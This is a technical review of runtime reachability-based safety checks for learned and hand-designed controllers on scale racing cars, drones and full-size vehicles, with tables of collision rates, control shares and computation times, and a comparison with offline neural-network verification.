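The simulation tests consisted of 1,440 drives of up to a minute each, 30 for each of 48 settings. The settings combine the four controllers with speeds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, time budgets of 10 and 25 milliseconds, and a track with or without six randomly placed cones. The car collided in 93 drives, or 6.5%. The camera and laser networks at 1.5 metres per second had 53 of these collisions in 240 drives, or 22%. The rate in the other drives was about 3%.

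The one-second reachtime suited the real car's stopping time, but the simulator models friction differently, so the simulated car needed a longer reachtime. The check covered the next second as designed, but by the time it rejected a command, the fallback sometimes had too little room to avoid a crash. When Musau and colleagues lengthened the reachtime, the collisions at 1.5 metres per second disappeared.

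The table shows the share of time each learned controller drove the car. The ranges for the real car cover the two time budgets.

| Controller | Speed (m/s) | Simulated, six cones | Simulated, no cones | Real car, no cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 0.5 | 78% | 94% | 12% |
| | 1.0 | 54% | 79% | 9–10% |
| | 1.5 | 38% | 53% | not tested |
| Laser network | 0.5 | 83% | 99% | 21–24% |
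| | 1.0 | 61% | 95% | 14–18% |
| | 1.5 | 33% | 44% | not tested |
| SAC | 0.5 | 43% | 50% | 16–26% |
| | 1.0 | 13% | 11% | 10–13% |
| | 1.5 | 9% | 9% | not tested |
| ARS | 0.5 | 67% | 69% | 16–21% |
| | 1.0 | 46% | 50% | 20–24% |
| | 1.5 | 27% | 31% | not tested |

In simulation, the reachability check overrode every controller more often at higher speeds, because the predicted path grows longer and reaches more walls and cones. It overrode SAC most often. SAC's reward favoured fast laps, so it took corners aggressively, and the check rejected many of its commands even on an empty track.

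### Eighty runs on the real car

On the real car, Musau and colleagues ran each controller five times at each combination of two speeds and two budgets, for a total of 80 runs. They left out the cones because the laboratory was too small. The car never collided, but the learned controllers drove only 9% to 26% of the time, and the fallback drove the rest.

The narrow track explains much of this. The simulated track is 2 metres wide at its narrowest point, while most of the real one is less than a metre wide. A 30-centimetre-wide car driving at 1 metre per second along the middle of a straight 90-centimetre corridor would hit the wall if it held a steering angle of 16 degrees for a full second, so the check rejects that command. But the network would hold the angle for only one control period, in which the car moves sideways by less than a millimetre. On a 2-metre track, the same car would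 move only about 62 centimetres sideways in a second even at 34 degrees, the limit for the controllers trained by trial and error, and the wall is 85 centimetres away.

A larger time budget barely helped. Averaged over the eight combinations of controller and speed, the learned controllers drove for 15.5% of the time with a 10-millisecond budget and 17.7% with 25 milliseconds. The extra time allows more refinement passes, which tighten the boxes, but most of the rejections probably came from the held command, which refinement can't correct.

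Requiring 25 control periods of safe proposals before returning control adds to the loss. If a learned controller drives 10% of the time and every takeover lasts only the minimum 1.25 seconds, it drives for an average of 0.14 seconds at a time, or about three commands.

The controllers were also trained in simulation, where camera images and laser scans differ from those on a real car. Musau and colleagues name the move to a real car as a cause of the heavy use of the fallback, though they consider the size of the track the main difficulty. Their results don't show how much each contributed, because both changed at once. Runs in a simulated copy of the laboratory track would have separated the two effects. Only SAC at 1 metre per second had no drop in its share of time in control on the real car, and that share was only 11% in simulation.

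The absence of collisions is limited evidence that the check works. Musau and colleagues report no runs in which the learned controllers drove the real car without the check, and none in which the fallback drove alone. Since the fallback was in control for at least 74% of the time in every setting, the result may mainly reflect how well it avoids walls at low speed. Neither publication gives the number of laps completed, so the distance driven is unclear. Even if the 80 runs were independent, seeing no collisions would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate of up to 3.7% per run, which is about the rate in most of the simulated settings.

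### What the timing figures cover

With a 10-millisecond budget, checks on the Jetson took 4.7 to 5.6 milliseconds on average, and between 0.5% and 1.7% of them exceeded the budget. With 25 milliseconds, they took 8.9 to 10.9 milliseconds on average, and at most 0.07% exceeded the budget, which is less than one late check a minute. Each run's longest check, averaged over the five runs of each setting, exceeded the budget in all eight settings with 10 milliseconds and in six of the eight with 25.

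The four rows in the journal article's table of Jetson timings are identical to the camera network's rows in the conference paper, so they are the same measurements and add no evidence. The article's timing tables give the number of runs per setting as 30, whereas the conference paper gives it as five for the runs on the car.

The narrow track made the deadline easier to meet. Most commands there were unsafe, and the program abandons a pass at the first box that touches a wall, so more passes would run to the end on a wider track. The simulations show the effect. Musau and colleagues report that the check took about 15 milliseconds on average on a laptop with a 25-millisecond budget, and 2.6% to 2.8% of checks were late, although the laptop has a much faster processor than the car. Running the simulator may also have slowed the laptop. The figure of fewer than 2% missed deadlines applies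 only to the Jetson.

Second, the learned controllers ran on a separate computer. *F1/10* (2019), the paper that introduced the platform, proposed using the car to test reachability software on the target hardware alongside the robot's other programs. The 2022 tests ran the reachability check on that hardware, but without the heaviest of those programs, the camera network.

### Races with other cars

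In the journal article, Musau and colleagues simulated races between two or three cars. (The tables label these numbers as opponents, but the text counts every car on the track.) The team tested the camera network, a path-following program and a gap-following program on one car. The other cars used the same gap-following program at 0.5 metres per second and tried to avoid collisions. The team ran each controller at three speeds, with and without cones, first without the check and then with it. Each setting had five one-minute runs.

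The table adds up the runs that ended in a collision.

| Controller | Two cars, no check | Two cars, check on | Three cars, no check | Three cars, check on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Path follower | 13 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gap follower | 5 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Overall, the check reduced collisions from 81 of 180 runs to 22. It eliminated them for the path follower, as the article reports. The article also reports a meaningful decrease for the other two controllers, but its tables support this only for the camera network. With the check, cars using that network still collided in four of five runs at 1.5 metres per second in two-car races with cones.

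The gap follower collided 6 times without the check and 10 times with it. All 10 collisions happened in two-car races at 0.5 metres per second, where it collided in every run with the check and in none without it. The same crash may have happened in all five runs with cones, because the share of commands that passed the check varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between them. The fallback is a slower version of the gap follower that drives at up to 0.3 metres per second and stops completely within half a metre of an obstacle. A car following at 0.5 metres per second would gain 20 centimetres on it every second. That might explain a collision from behind, but the same fallback caused no collisions when the tested car was set to drive faster. Musau and colleagues do not discuss these collisions.

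It is also odd that, with the check on, every collision occurred in a two-car race, since more cars should make a race harder. Something else about the two-car races, such as the starting positions, may have mattered more, but five runs per setting are too few to tell.

The runs without the check also show that its ratings are only loosely related to collisions. The path follower drove straight into cones in every run at 0.5 metres per second, although the check rated about 97% of its commands safe. A few unsafe commands just before the impact are enough for a crash. In three-car races with cones at 1 metre per second, the gap follower never collided, although the check rated 36% of its commands unsafe. It often steers close to walls and other cars on its way to the widest gap, and a command that would be dangerous if held for a full second does no harm when the next one corrects it.

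Musau and colleagues report that a much longer reachtime eliminated all the remaining collisions in later runs, but the fallback then drove much more of the time in place of the network. They give no figures for this trade-off.

### Uncertain constants and uncertain positions

Musau and colleagues also tested how much uncertainty the check can tolerate before it stops the network from driving. They replaced the constants in the car's motor model with intervals, widened them in steps of five percentage points, and measured the reachable set and the camera network's share of the driving. They did this once with the car's exact position from the simulator and once with a particle filter's estimate. The whole uncertainty study covers more than 6,000 one-minute runs.

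The area in the table is the total area of all the boxes in one prediction. Neighbouring boxes overlap and each is enlarged to cover the body of the car, so only the relative growth is meaningful.

| Uncertainty in the constants | Area, exact position | Network in control | Area, particle filter | Network in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.90 | 80% | 10.15 | 77% |
| 15% | 10.56 | 76% | 20.30 | 65% |
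| 25% | 19.02 | 56% | 28.28 | 52% |
| 35% | 30.82 | 39% | 40.47 | 33% |
| 40% | 39.39 | 37% | 591.92 | 18% |
| 45% | 47.71 | 38% | 2,443.18 | 1.6% |

When the car's position is known exactly, the network loses little until the uncertainty exceeds 15%. The reachable set is by then more than three times as large, but the simulated track is wide enough to accommodate it. On the narrow laboratory track, the network would probably lose control at much lower uncertainty.

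The constants have a strong effect because two of them are multiplied together. The car settles towards the speed $c_m(u_v - c_h)$. If both $c_m$ and $c_h$ may be 45% too high or too low, this speed can be anywhere from roughly a third to twice its nominal value, and the check has to allow for that whole range.

For the exact position, the figures from Musau and colleagues fit a quadratic curve better than the exponential growth of the set that they describe. The square root of the area rises by 0.5 to 0.7 with every five percentage points of uncertainty, as expected if the length and width of the boxes both grow roughly in proportion to the uncertainty. In their figures, halving the uncertainty from 40% to 20% removes about 68% of the excess area, and halving it again removes about 61% of the rest.

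With exact constants, the particle filter makes the reachable set 3.5 times as large as an exact position does, because the program computes a reachable set from each of the filter's possible positions. The network's share of driving time falls by less than three percentage points. As uncertainty in the constants rises to 35%, the ratio between the two areas shrinks. In the next step, the area with the filter grows almost fifteenfold, while the area with an exact position grows by only 28%, so the constants cannot explain the jump. The filter may have lost the car's position in many of those runs, with its estimates scattered across the track, but Musau and colleagues give no cause. By 45% uncertainty, the fallback drives almost all the time.

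Uncertainty about the other cars' positions and speeds had a smaller effect. It enlarges the regions that the check treats as occupied, which matters only when another car is close. The fallback also keeps control until the network has proposed safe commands for 30 periods in a row (up from 25 before the journal article), which tends to keep the cars apart.

### Later tests on small cars

Since 2022, several groups have used reachable sets on small cars in ways that avoid the held command. In *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023), Bogomolov, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues predict where the other cars could be and remove those regions from the free track. Their program then draws a polygon in the remaining space that contains the car and its next target, and an optimiser plans a path within it. The reachable sets therefore limit the choice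 of plan from the start, whereas the earlier check could only reject a command. They tested this in the F1/10 simulator, with exact positions for all cars.

Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, check whole plans on a palm-sized car at 1/28 scale. In each control period, their program draws 1,024 random sequences of 30 commands and uses mixed monotone reachability to compute boxes for each one. It discards every sequence whose boxes leave the track and sends the first command of the best one that remains. Because the commands in a sequence can change every 20 milliseconds, a plan can follow a bend, and the program rejects fewer safe plans on a narrow track. The model has six state variables and includes tyre forces, so it also covers speeds at which the tyres slip.

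In simulation, Gould and colleagues compared this planner with one that checks only a single predicted path for each sequence. Each planner drove 540 three-lap runs with artificial disturbances. The simpler planner crashed 141 times and the planner with reachable sets crashed 26 times, a reduction of 82%. Gould and colleagues report a reduction of more than 99% because they exclude 25 crashes in which the car started so close to the edge of the track that it probably had no safe command. The planner with reachable sets completed 504 runs, compared with 44 for the simpler planner. The simpler planner succeeded with only one tuning, whereas tuning had little effect on the results of the planner with reachable sets.

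Precision slowed the car slightly. In another simulated comparison, with a model of three state variables, the car averaged 0.98 metres per second, while a planner that uses a Hamilton–Jacobi value function had reached 1.04 on the same track. However, computing that function beforehand took more than 38 hours and 719 megabytes. For the six-variable model, the computation took more than 115 hours even on a coarser grid, and the car that used the result crashed before completing three laps.

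In the test on the real car, the planner ran nearly 60 times a second, and the car completed more than 35 laps without a collision. That is about three minutes of driving at the lap times from the simulation. The planner ran on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, which sent commands to the car by radio, and cameras around the track measured the car's position. The implementation checks only the four corners of each box against the edge of the track, a shortcut that the proof does not cover. The planner also has no fallback, so if no plan passes, the car has no verified command to follow. Because each plan covers only 0.6 seconds, a plan that passes can still end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

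Researchers have also applied learned value functions to small cars. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes one that corrects an imitation-learned controller's commands in simulation, using a seven-variable model of an F1/10 car. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained a safety filter that takes as input more than 16,000 numbers describing the car's surroundings. It worked on tracks not used in training and on a physical remote-controlled car, where a motion-capture system located the car and a laptop did the computing. Training penalises false "safe" results but does not rule them out.

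*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a reachability check to supervise a language model. The model planned five steps at a time for a JetRacer, another small car, and a program used recorded data to compute reachable sets for each plan. The car reached its goal without touching the obstacles, again in a room with motion-capture cameras. The test was a demonstration and gives no collision rate.

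A small robot can also run the check onboard if most of the computation is done at design time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* takes this approach because online reachability may miss its deadlines on embedded computers. The method computes in advance the states from which several trusted controllers can recover, and the robot combines these results as it drives. On a small two-wheeled robot with an imitation-learned controller, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, compared with averages of 5 to 11 milliseconds for the racing car's check. The robot's model has only two state variables, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error, which made the design-time computation much easier than it would be for a car among moving obstacles.

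## Tests on drones and full-size road vehicles

A one-tenth-scale car driving at 1.5 metres per second can stop within a metre, and a crash does little damage. Drones and full-size road vehicles leave less room for error, because a drone has to stay in the air while it avoids a collision and a full-size car can cover many metres before its computer finishes a check. The table lists four tests on such vehicles. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real embedded computer runs the check while another program simulates the robot's motion.

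| Test | Vehicle | Computer | State variables | Reachtime | Compute time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llanes and colleagues, 2021 | Two simulated 1.5 kg drones, hardware in the loop | Jetson Nano | 10 | 5 s | 4.7–5.6 ms |
| Llanes and colleagues, 2022 | Two real 700 g drones | Jetson TX2 on each drone | 8 | 1 s | Mostly 2.5–3.0 ms |
| Althoff and Dolan, 2014 | Real Cadillac SRX, virtual traffic | Separate laptop | 7 | 7.5 s | 4.2 s |
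| Du and colleagues, 2019 | Real electric car and pedestrian | The car's own computers | 5 | 3 s | About 0.1 s |

The drone programs predicted motion 300 to 1,100 times faster than real time, the electric car's program about 31 times faster, and the Cadillac's only 1.8 times faster. Much of the difference comes from how the programs represent sets. The drone programs simulated the two corners of one box, while the Cadillac's program advanced zonotopes of up to 1,400 generators through 750 steps, on a laptop more than a decade old.

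### Two drones sent to the same point

In both drone tests, an unsafe controller commanded two multirotor drones, moving only in a vertical plane, to fly to the same point. A backup controller treats the drones as two masses joined by a spring with friction, so that they settle one metre apart both sideways and in height. In every control cycle, the program uses mixed monotone boxes to predict where the drones would go if they switched to the backup controller immediately. It then changes the unsafe command as little as necessary to keep the backup's safe region within reach. The backup controller takes over only if no such command exists.

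In the 2021 test, Llanes and colleagues simulated the drones' motion and their autopilot software for 60 seconds. The filter kept the drones' separation within 25 centimetres of the intended arrangement, which was the test's safety limit. Adjusting the command took another 0.3 to 0.9 milliseconds, so the program could run up to 100 times a second. The adjustment had to satisfy 132 constraints, 128 of which came from checking two conditions against all 64 combinations of extreme disturbances. One more independent disturbance would double those 128.

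In the 2022 test, Llanes and colleagues flew two real quadrotors, each with its own Jetson TX2. A separate flight controller on each drone ran the motors and followed the commanded roll rate. It responded much faster than the drone's other motion changed, so the program could treat the roll rate as a direct command. This removed two state variables and cut the number of box corners from 1,024 to 256. The whole computation could have run 250 times a second, but the drones ran it 100 times a second.

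After the drones had taken off and settled a metre apart, the unsafe controller sent both to a point two metres above the ground. The filter let its commands through at first, then corrected them more and more strongly as the drones got closer. The drones ended up on either side of the target, a safe distance apart.

The computation ran on board, but motion-capture cameras around the room measured the drones' positions. The paper describes a single flight with a controller built to cause a collision, so it gives no failure rate.

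The flight also provides little evidence about disturbances. The assumed limit on vertical disturbances was 0.0001 metres per second squared, which for a 700-gram drone is a force equal to the weight of about 7 milligrams. The sideways limit was 200 times smaller. Any draught exceeds these limits, and so does the air that one drone's rotors push onto another. The program could still keep the drones apart because it started each prediction from a new measurement, but the proof did not cover the real air in the room.

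### What changes when the robot flies

A car can brake as soon as its brakes respond, but a quadrotor has to tilt first, because its rotors push only along its own vertical axis. To slow down at 4 metres per second squared without losing height, it has to tilt by about 22 degrees. At a roll rate of one radian per second, it takes 0.39 seconds to reach that angle and another 0.39 seconds to level out at the end. From 5 metres per second, it stops in 4.1 metres, compared with 3.1 metres for a car with the same deceleration and no brake delay.

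A simpler safety filter that considers only a command's immediate effect on sideways distance cannot protect a hovering drone, because the drone must tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Llanes and colleagues avoid this by predicting a full second of the backup manoeuvre, including the tilt.

A drone can hover safely only while its battery lasts and the wind stays within the assumed limits. A complete fallback therefore has to include a landing, and the reachability check has to confirm that the landing place stays clear.

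Weight limits the choice of computer on a drone. The power needed to hover is proportional to weight^1.5, so adding 100 grams to a 700-gram drone increases it by about 22%. With five-inch propellers, a common size for such a drone, ideal rotors would need about 50 watts to hover at 700 grams. The embedded computer on which Weekly and Bayen solved for backward tubes had a 120-watt power limit. A drone this small could not carry it for long, while the Cadillac weighed 2.3 tonnes and could easily carry a laptop.

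Free flight in three dimensions would also take more computation. Even if two drones kept a fixed heading, the model would need 13 state variables (six velocities, four tilt angles and three relative distances). Each box would have 8,192 corners to test, 32 times as many as in the real flight.

The two drones are also unusually easy to predict, because both follow the same filter and would both use the same backup controller. In a larger group, each drone depends on messages from the others. If the position of a neighbour flying at 5 metres per second arrives 0.1 seconds late, the neighbour may be 50 centimetres from the reported position.

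Taylor Johnson's project on groups of drones, which ran from 2015 to 2017, studied such effects in simulation. Its final report, published by the Air Force Research Laboratory, shows 64 simulated agents forming a flock in 36 seconds. In other simulations, the flock broke apart when the agents had limited motor power, unsynchronised clocks and delayed messages. The project combined real-time reachability with a distributed form of the Simplex architecture, which is meant to keep the group safe during a fault and let it resume its mission afterwards. The simulations show why a group needs such protection, but do not measure how well a reachability check prevents collisions between real drones.

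### Lane changes on a Cadillac

Althoff and Dolan tested their method on a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for automated driving. On a former steel production site in Pittsburgh, the car made a double lane change, as if passing an obstacle, at 7.5 metres per second. It did this 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface.

The laptop computed where the car could be throughout the manoeuvre, taking its steering controller into account. Althoff and Dolan point out that a car can stray more than a metre from its planned path in an emergency swerve, so a fixed margin around the path, though simpler, would have to be too wide for the car to drive slowly through a narrow gap.

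The program guesses the linearisation error by enlarging the previous step's error set by a factor of 1.8. If the actual error does not fit inside, the program returns "unsafe" instead of trying a larger guess. This may cause a false alarm, but it also keeps the running time predictable, so the computation always ends on schedule.

The 4.2-second computation is usable only if the car plans far ahead, because the car travels about 32 metres while the laptop computes. An oncoming car could travel another 35 metres in that time, so the sensors have to detect it about 67 metres farther away than they would for an instantaneous check.

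For safety, Althoff and Dolan used a virtual obstacle and virtual oncoming cars. They assumed that the other drivers would stay in their lanes and drive at up to 8.4 metres per second, 20% above the speed limit, and they analysed three situations:

- An oncoming car starts 110 to 120 metres away. The plan passes the check, and the Cadillac can go around the obstacle.
- The oncoming car starts 85 to 95 metres away. The plan fails, so the Cadillac follows its previous verified plan and stops behind the obstacle.
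- The oncoming car starts far enough away but leaves its lane after 5.9 seconds. The program stops assuming that this driver keeps to the lane, and the Cadillac plans to brake. The check confirms that it will be standing still before the other car could hit it.

The first two situations differ by 25 metres, which the two cars together could cover in about 1.6 seconds.

The third situation shows that Althoff and Dolan's check guarantees only legal safety, meaning that the automated car does not cause a collision, although another driver may still hit it. The situation also shows that the program was too slow for emergencies. At the speed measured for the lane change, checking a two-second stop would take about 1.1 seconds, but Althoff and Dolan estimate that an emergency, such as a child stepping into the road, requires an answer within about 0.1 seconds. They planned to store verified evasive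 manoeuvres for such cases.

The drives tested the steering model better than they tested the fallback. For speed control, the car accepted only a target speed, which its built-in cruise control followed. Althoff and Dolan could not model the cruise control, so they drove at constant speed. The check included a braking manoeuvre that the car never carried out, so the drives gave no evidence about the delay of the car's brakes.

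The uncertainty limits were also provisional. Althoff and Dolan allowed for disturbances in how the car turned and slipped sideways, but set the disturbances in speed and position to zero. They left it to later work to derive limits from extensive test drives, and expected more variation in other places and other weather.

The reachable set in Althoff and Dolan's paper starts from a box around the recorded starting states of all the runs, so they must have computed that particular set after the drives. They nevertheless describe the work as the first non-trivial formal verification during the operation of an automated vehicle. The evidence for this is that the program could finish before the manoeuvre ended. A harder test would be to have the car rely on the result when passing real traffic.

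### A small electric car and a pedestrian

Du and colleagues used a Polaris GEM, a small electric car, in an indoor arena of about 280 square metres. Its software checked whether the car might hit a pedestrian in the next three seconds if it kept following its path at the set speed. If so, the car braked. The check took 0.096 seconds for three seconds of motion and 0.163 seconds for five.

Before the drive, the program uses sample drives of the model to learn how quickly two paths that start close together can separate. On the road, it simulates a few paths and uses this rate to widen each one. This takes much less computation than propagating a set through the equations, but the learned rate may be too low because the samples may not include the worst case.

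In simulations that Du and colleagues replayed offline, the car was sometimes outside its predicted set. With the smallest starting set, the prediction contained the car's true position in 95.8% of time steps for a three-second look-ahead and 92.1% for five seconds. With the largest starting set, the five-second figure was 96.9%. The check is therefore not strictly sound, even for the car's own motion. With a larger starting set, the car leaves its predicted set less often but brakes more often.

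Du and colleagues report two drives with the real car. In one, the pedestrian walked alongside the lane, and the car passed without braking. In the other, the pedestrian's predicted path crossed the lane, and the car braked. They obtained the same two outcomes in simulation.

A three-second look-ahead leaves enough room to brake for stationary obstacles. At 5 metres per second, it covers 15 metres, almost five times the stopping distance in the earlier wall example. The program can also predict the braking manoeuvre and alert the pedestrian if the car may be unable to avoid a collision.

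The long look-ahead helps less with people, who can turn within a step. The car relied on the pedestrian's most probable intention, and Du and colleagues tested only cases where that prediction was correct. They also had difficulty synchronising the car's programs, which noticeably affected the safety assessment. Pedestrian predictions arrived only five times a second, so even a 0.1-second check used older information.

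The car also used a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, and the check did not cover that network. If the network missed a person, the unsafe set would not include that person, and the check could pass while the car drove towards them.

### City traffic in simulation

The Cadillac drives involved two lanes and a few virtual road users. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) applied a similar approach to critical situations recorded in real city traffic. Their program allowed for any behaviour by other road users that the traffic rules permit, and supplied a fallback when an intended trajectory was unsafe.

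The most informative test used a planner that ignored other road users, and the automated car still executed only safe trajectories. This resembles using an untrusted neural network, because the check alone had to catch unsafe plans. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes an earlier design that also checks each planned trajectory separately, so engineers can add it to existing planning software.

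In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020), Althoff reports that in simulations the safety module prevented accidents without making the car drive worse, and that the car came to a safe stop in emergencies. Recorded traffic makes the simulated situations more realistic than invented ones, but a recorded driver cannot react to what the simulated car does. If the simulated car brakes where the original car did not, the recorded car behind it keeps coming, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve into the next lane. Simulation also leaves out brake delays and sensor errors unless the engineers model them.

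Pek and colleagues concluded that the technique could drastically reduce the number of accidents. The simulations support this for accidents that an automated car would cause while other people follow the rules. They do not show how many accidents would remain when people break the rules, which is common in city traffic. A pedestrian who crosses at a red light may be legally at fault, but the car should still try to stop. The Cadillac's program stopped assuming that a road user would follow a rule once it detected a violation, but by then the car may have had too little room to stop.

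The law may also require a car to do more than avoid being at fault. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, cite the German road traffic act as amended in 2021, which requires an accident prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. They argue that engineers then need a reliable way to determine whether a collision is avoidable. If a car's software classifies a collision as unavoidable too early, the car might prepare for the impact instead of swerving. Determining this reliably requires a backward tube computed with an accurate enough model and a small enough numerical error.

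### Learned controllers and the distance driven

The controllers in the two drone tests, the Cadillac's tracking controller and the electric car's speed and steering controllers were designed by hand. The learned controllers described so far drove smaller robots, such as the one-tenth-scale cars and the wheeled robot that Bajcsy and colleagues steered from camera images.

The safety proof holds for both hand-designed and learned controllers, but the type of controller affects how useful the vehicle is. A hand-designed controller that follows a smooth path rarely proposes a dangerous command, so an imprecise check may seldom interfere with it. A neural network that cuts corners would trigger the check more often, as the racing car's SAC controller did. The drone tests used a controller that always tried to cause a collision. These results don't show how often a check would interrupt a learned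 controller on a full-size car during an ordinary journey.

The distances were also short. The Cadillac's 27 manoeuvres, each lasting 7.5 seconds at 7.5 metres per second, add up to about 1.5 kilometres. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that establishing acceptable safety across all possible scenarios would take tens of billions of miles of road tests. They consider formal methods, which include reachability analysis, better at covering many scenarios, but rate the models these methods use as less realistic than simulation or road tests.

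Reachability analysis can reduce the number of traffic situations that engineers have to drive through, but they still have to test their model of the car against recorded motion. They can record hard braking and swerving on a closed track. Predictions about other road users need separate evidence from public roads, including how often drivers exceed the assumed speed limit or leave their lane without warning.

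## Whether online checking avoids the limits of offline proofs

Engineers can try to prove, before a robot moves, that its neural network will always drive it safely. Such a proof would make online checking unnecessary, but computers can so far complete one only for small systems. Musau and colleagues give this as a reason for checking online. Most methods for analysing neural networks do not scale to the millions of parameters in practical ones, while Musau and colleagues' check needs only the network's command. Online checking therefore avoids the difficulties that come from the network, but others remain, and it adds some of its own.

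### What an offline proof has to cover

An offline proof covers the closed loop, in which the network's command changes the robot's state and the new state changes the next command. The proof must hold for every state from which the robot may start and at every moment until the task ends, and it must account for the network's computation in each control period. If the network uses sensor readings instead of the state, the proof also needs a model that gives the readings for every state.

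*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition between tools that attempt such proofs. In 2026, four tools ran on the same server and attempted 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car that follows another at about 30 metres per second. The front car suddenly slows down, and the tools must show that the gap stays large enough for five seconds, or 50 control periods.

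Another benchmark resembles the racing car problem. A network with one layer of 500 neurons drives a simple model car to a goal region within ten seconds. The network has about 3,500 parameters, fewer than the racing car's laser network, and receives the exact state, so the proof needs no sensor model. The car starts in a box 5 centimetres wide in each direction, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians and its speed to within 0.01 metres per second.

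A proof for that box covers very little of what a real car might do. It would take about five billion boxes of that size to cover a 10-by-10-metre area, all headings and speeds up to 2 metres per second. Larger boxes would reduce the number, but each proof would be harder because its reachable sets would start wider.

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This switching makes a network hard to analyze over a whole set of inputs, because some neurons may be on for some inputs and off for others, and $n$ such neurons can combine in up to $2^n$ ways. Sasaki and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

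Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) report in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* how long such proofs take on a desktop processor. They tested networks with half, the same and twice the number of neurons in the competition's controllers. The ranges in the table cover all three sizes.

| System | State variables | Time steps | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC: reaches the goal | FaBRIC: avoids unsafe states |
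|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 2–3 s | 10–17 s | 6–9 s |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 19–49 min | 4–6 min | 4–7 min |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 10 | 97–120 min | 122–178 min | 58–70 min |

FaBRIC shortens the horizon by working from both ends. For the car, it computes 47 steps forwards from the starting set and 3 steps backwards from the goal or the unsafe states. To prove that the car reaches its goal, FaBRIC checks that the forward set at step 47 lies inside the backward set. That backward set may contain only states that lead to the goal under every disturbance, so FaBRIC underapproximates it. To prove that the car avoids unsafe states, FaBRIC checks that no earlier forward set contains an unsafe state and that the forward set at step 47 does not overlap the backward set. Here the backward set must contain every state that could lead to an unsafe one under some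 disturbance, so FaBRIC overapproximates it.

Forward analysis can prove both properties in one run, while FaBRIC needs two. FaBRIC was still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for the car, but it took up to twice as long for the aircraft.

At this scale, network size had a modest effect on analysis time. For the aircraft, the slowest forward analysis took only 24% longer than the fastest, although the largest network had four times as many neurons as the smallest. Analyzing the aircraft took longer than analyzing the car, despite using a fifth as many time steps, probably because the aircraft has two more state variables and more complicated equations.

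*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to tenfold in the tools, for example on the cart benchmark. But the racing car's camera network has 1,595,511 parameters, hundreds of times as many as the networks in these benchmarks.

### Which difficulties disappear online

The online check does the same work for a network of any size because it never uses the network's weights. At 1 metre per second and with a budget of 25 milliseconds, the racing car's check took 9.36 milliseconds on average with the camera network and 9.35 with the laser network, which has 4,685 parameters. The times are this close partly because the same time budget limits both checks. Running the network still takes processor time of its own.

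The online check remains valid when engineers retrain the network because it uses the command that the motors will actually receive. An offline proof holds for only one set of weights, so every update requires a new proof. It may not even hold after engineers round the weights to fit a small processor, since rounding slightly changes the function the network computes.

The online check also needs no sensor model, because it does not depend on which image led to a command. This is its biggest advantage for a network that takes camera images as input.

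Online checking also works in new surroundings. An offline proof for the laser network would hold for only one track, because the distance readings depend on the walls, and adding one cone would invalidate it. The online check takes the obstacles as input, so Musau and colleagues could put cones on the track even though their networks had never encountered them in training.

However, the online check relies on correct data about the obstacles and the robot's position. On a robot that has to find obstacles itself, the check might use the same camera as the network. If glare hides a traffic cone from that camera, the network may steer towards the cone and the check may approve the command. An offline proof doesn't remove this problem, because its sensor model could also leave out glare.

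Online checking makes the starting states much easier to cover. Each check begins from one small box around the measured state, so it can skip the billions of boxes that the robot may never visit. However, the racing car has to perform 72,000 checks an hour for as long as it drives. An online check can also fail while the robot is moving, whereas engineers would discover a failed offline proof months before anyone relied on the robot.

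Online checking only partly avoids the growth of uncertainty over time. The induction argument replaces one proof of the whole journey with a series of short checks, but each check must still extend to the end of the fallback, so its horizon grows with the robot's speed.

The number of state variables limits online checking as much as offline proofs, especially when backward tubes are computed on a grid. The robot also has only milliseconds to finish the computation, while engineers can spend hours on an offline proof. Both kinds of proof depend on the plant model.

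Online checking adds three problems. Engineers have to verify the fallback, which requires an offline proof, though for a much simpler controller. They also have to show that the check finishes in time, or that the robot is safe when it doesn't. Finally, the check may override the network so often that training the network was hardly worthwhile, as on the real racing car, where the fallback was in control most of the time.

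### Predicting the network's next commands

Many of those overrides probably came from the assumption that the car holds its current command for a full second. To relax that assumption, the program has to bound the commands the network could send from every state in the predicted set.

For example, a robot moves sideways in a corridor, and a network steers it towards the centre line 20 times a second. If $y$ is the distance from the line, with positive values on the left, the network commands a sideways speed of

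$$u = 4\max(0, -y) - 4\max(0, y),$$

which equals $-4y$. The network therefore has two ReLU neurons. If the robot is 30 centimetres to the left, the first command is 1.2 metres per second to the right. Held for a second, it would carry the robot 90 centimetres past the centre line. If the corridor leaves only 45 centimetres on each side, the held-command check returns "unsafe". The network actually reduces the distance by a fifth in each period, so after a second the robot is 3.5 millimetres from the line.

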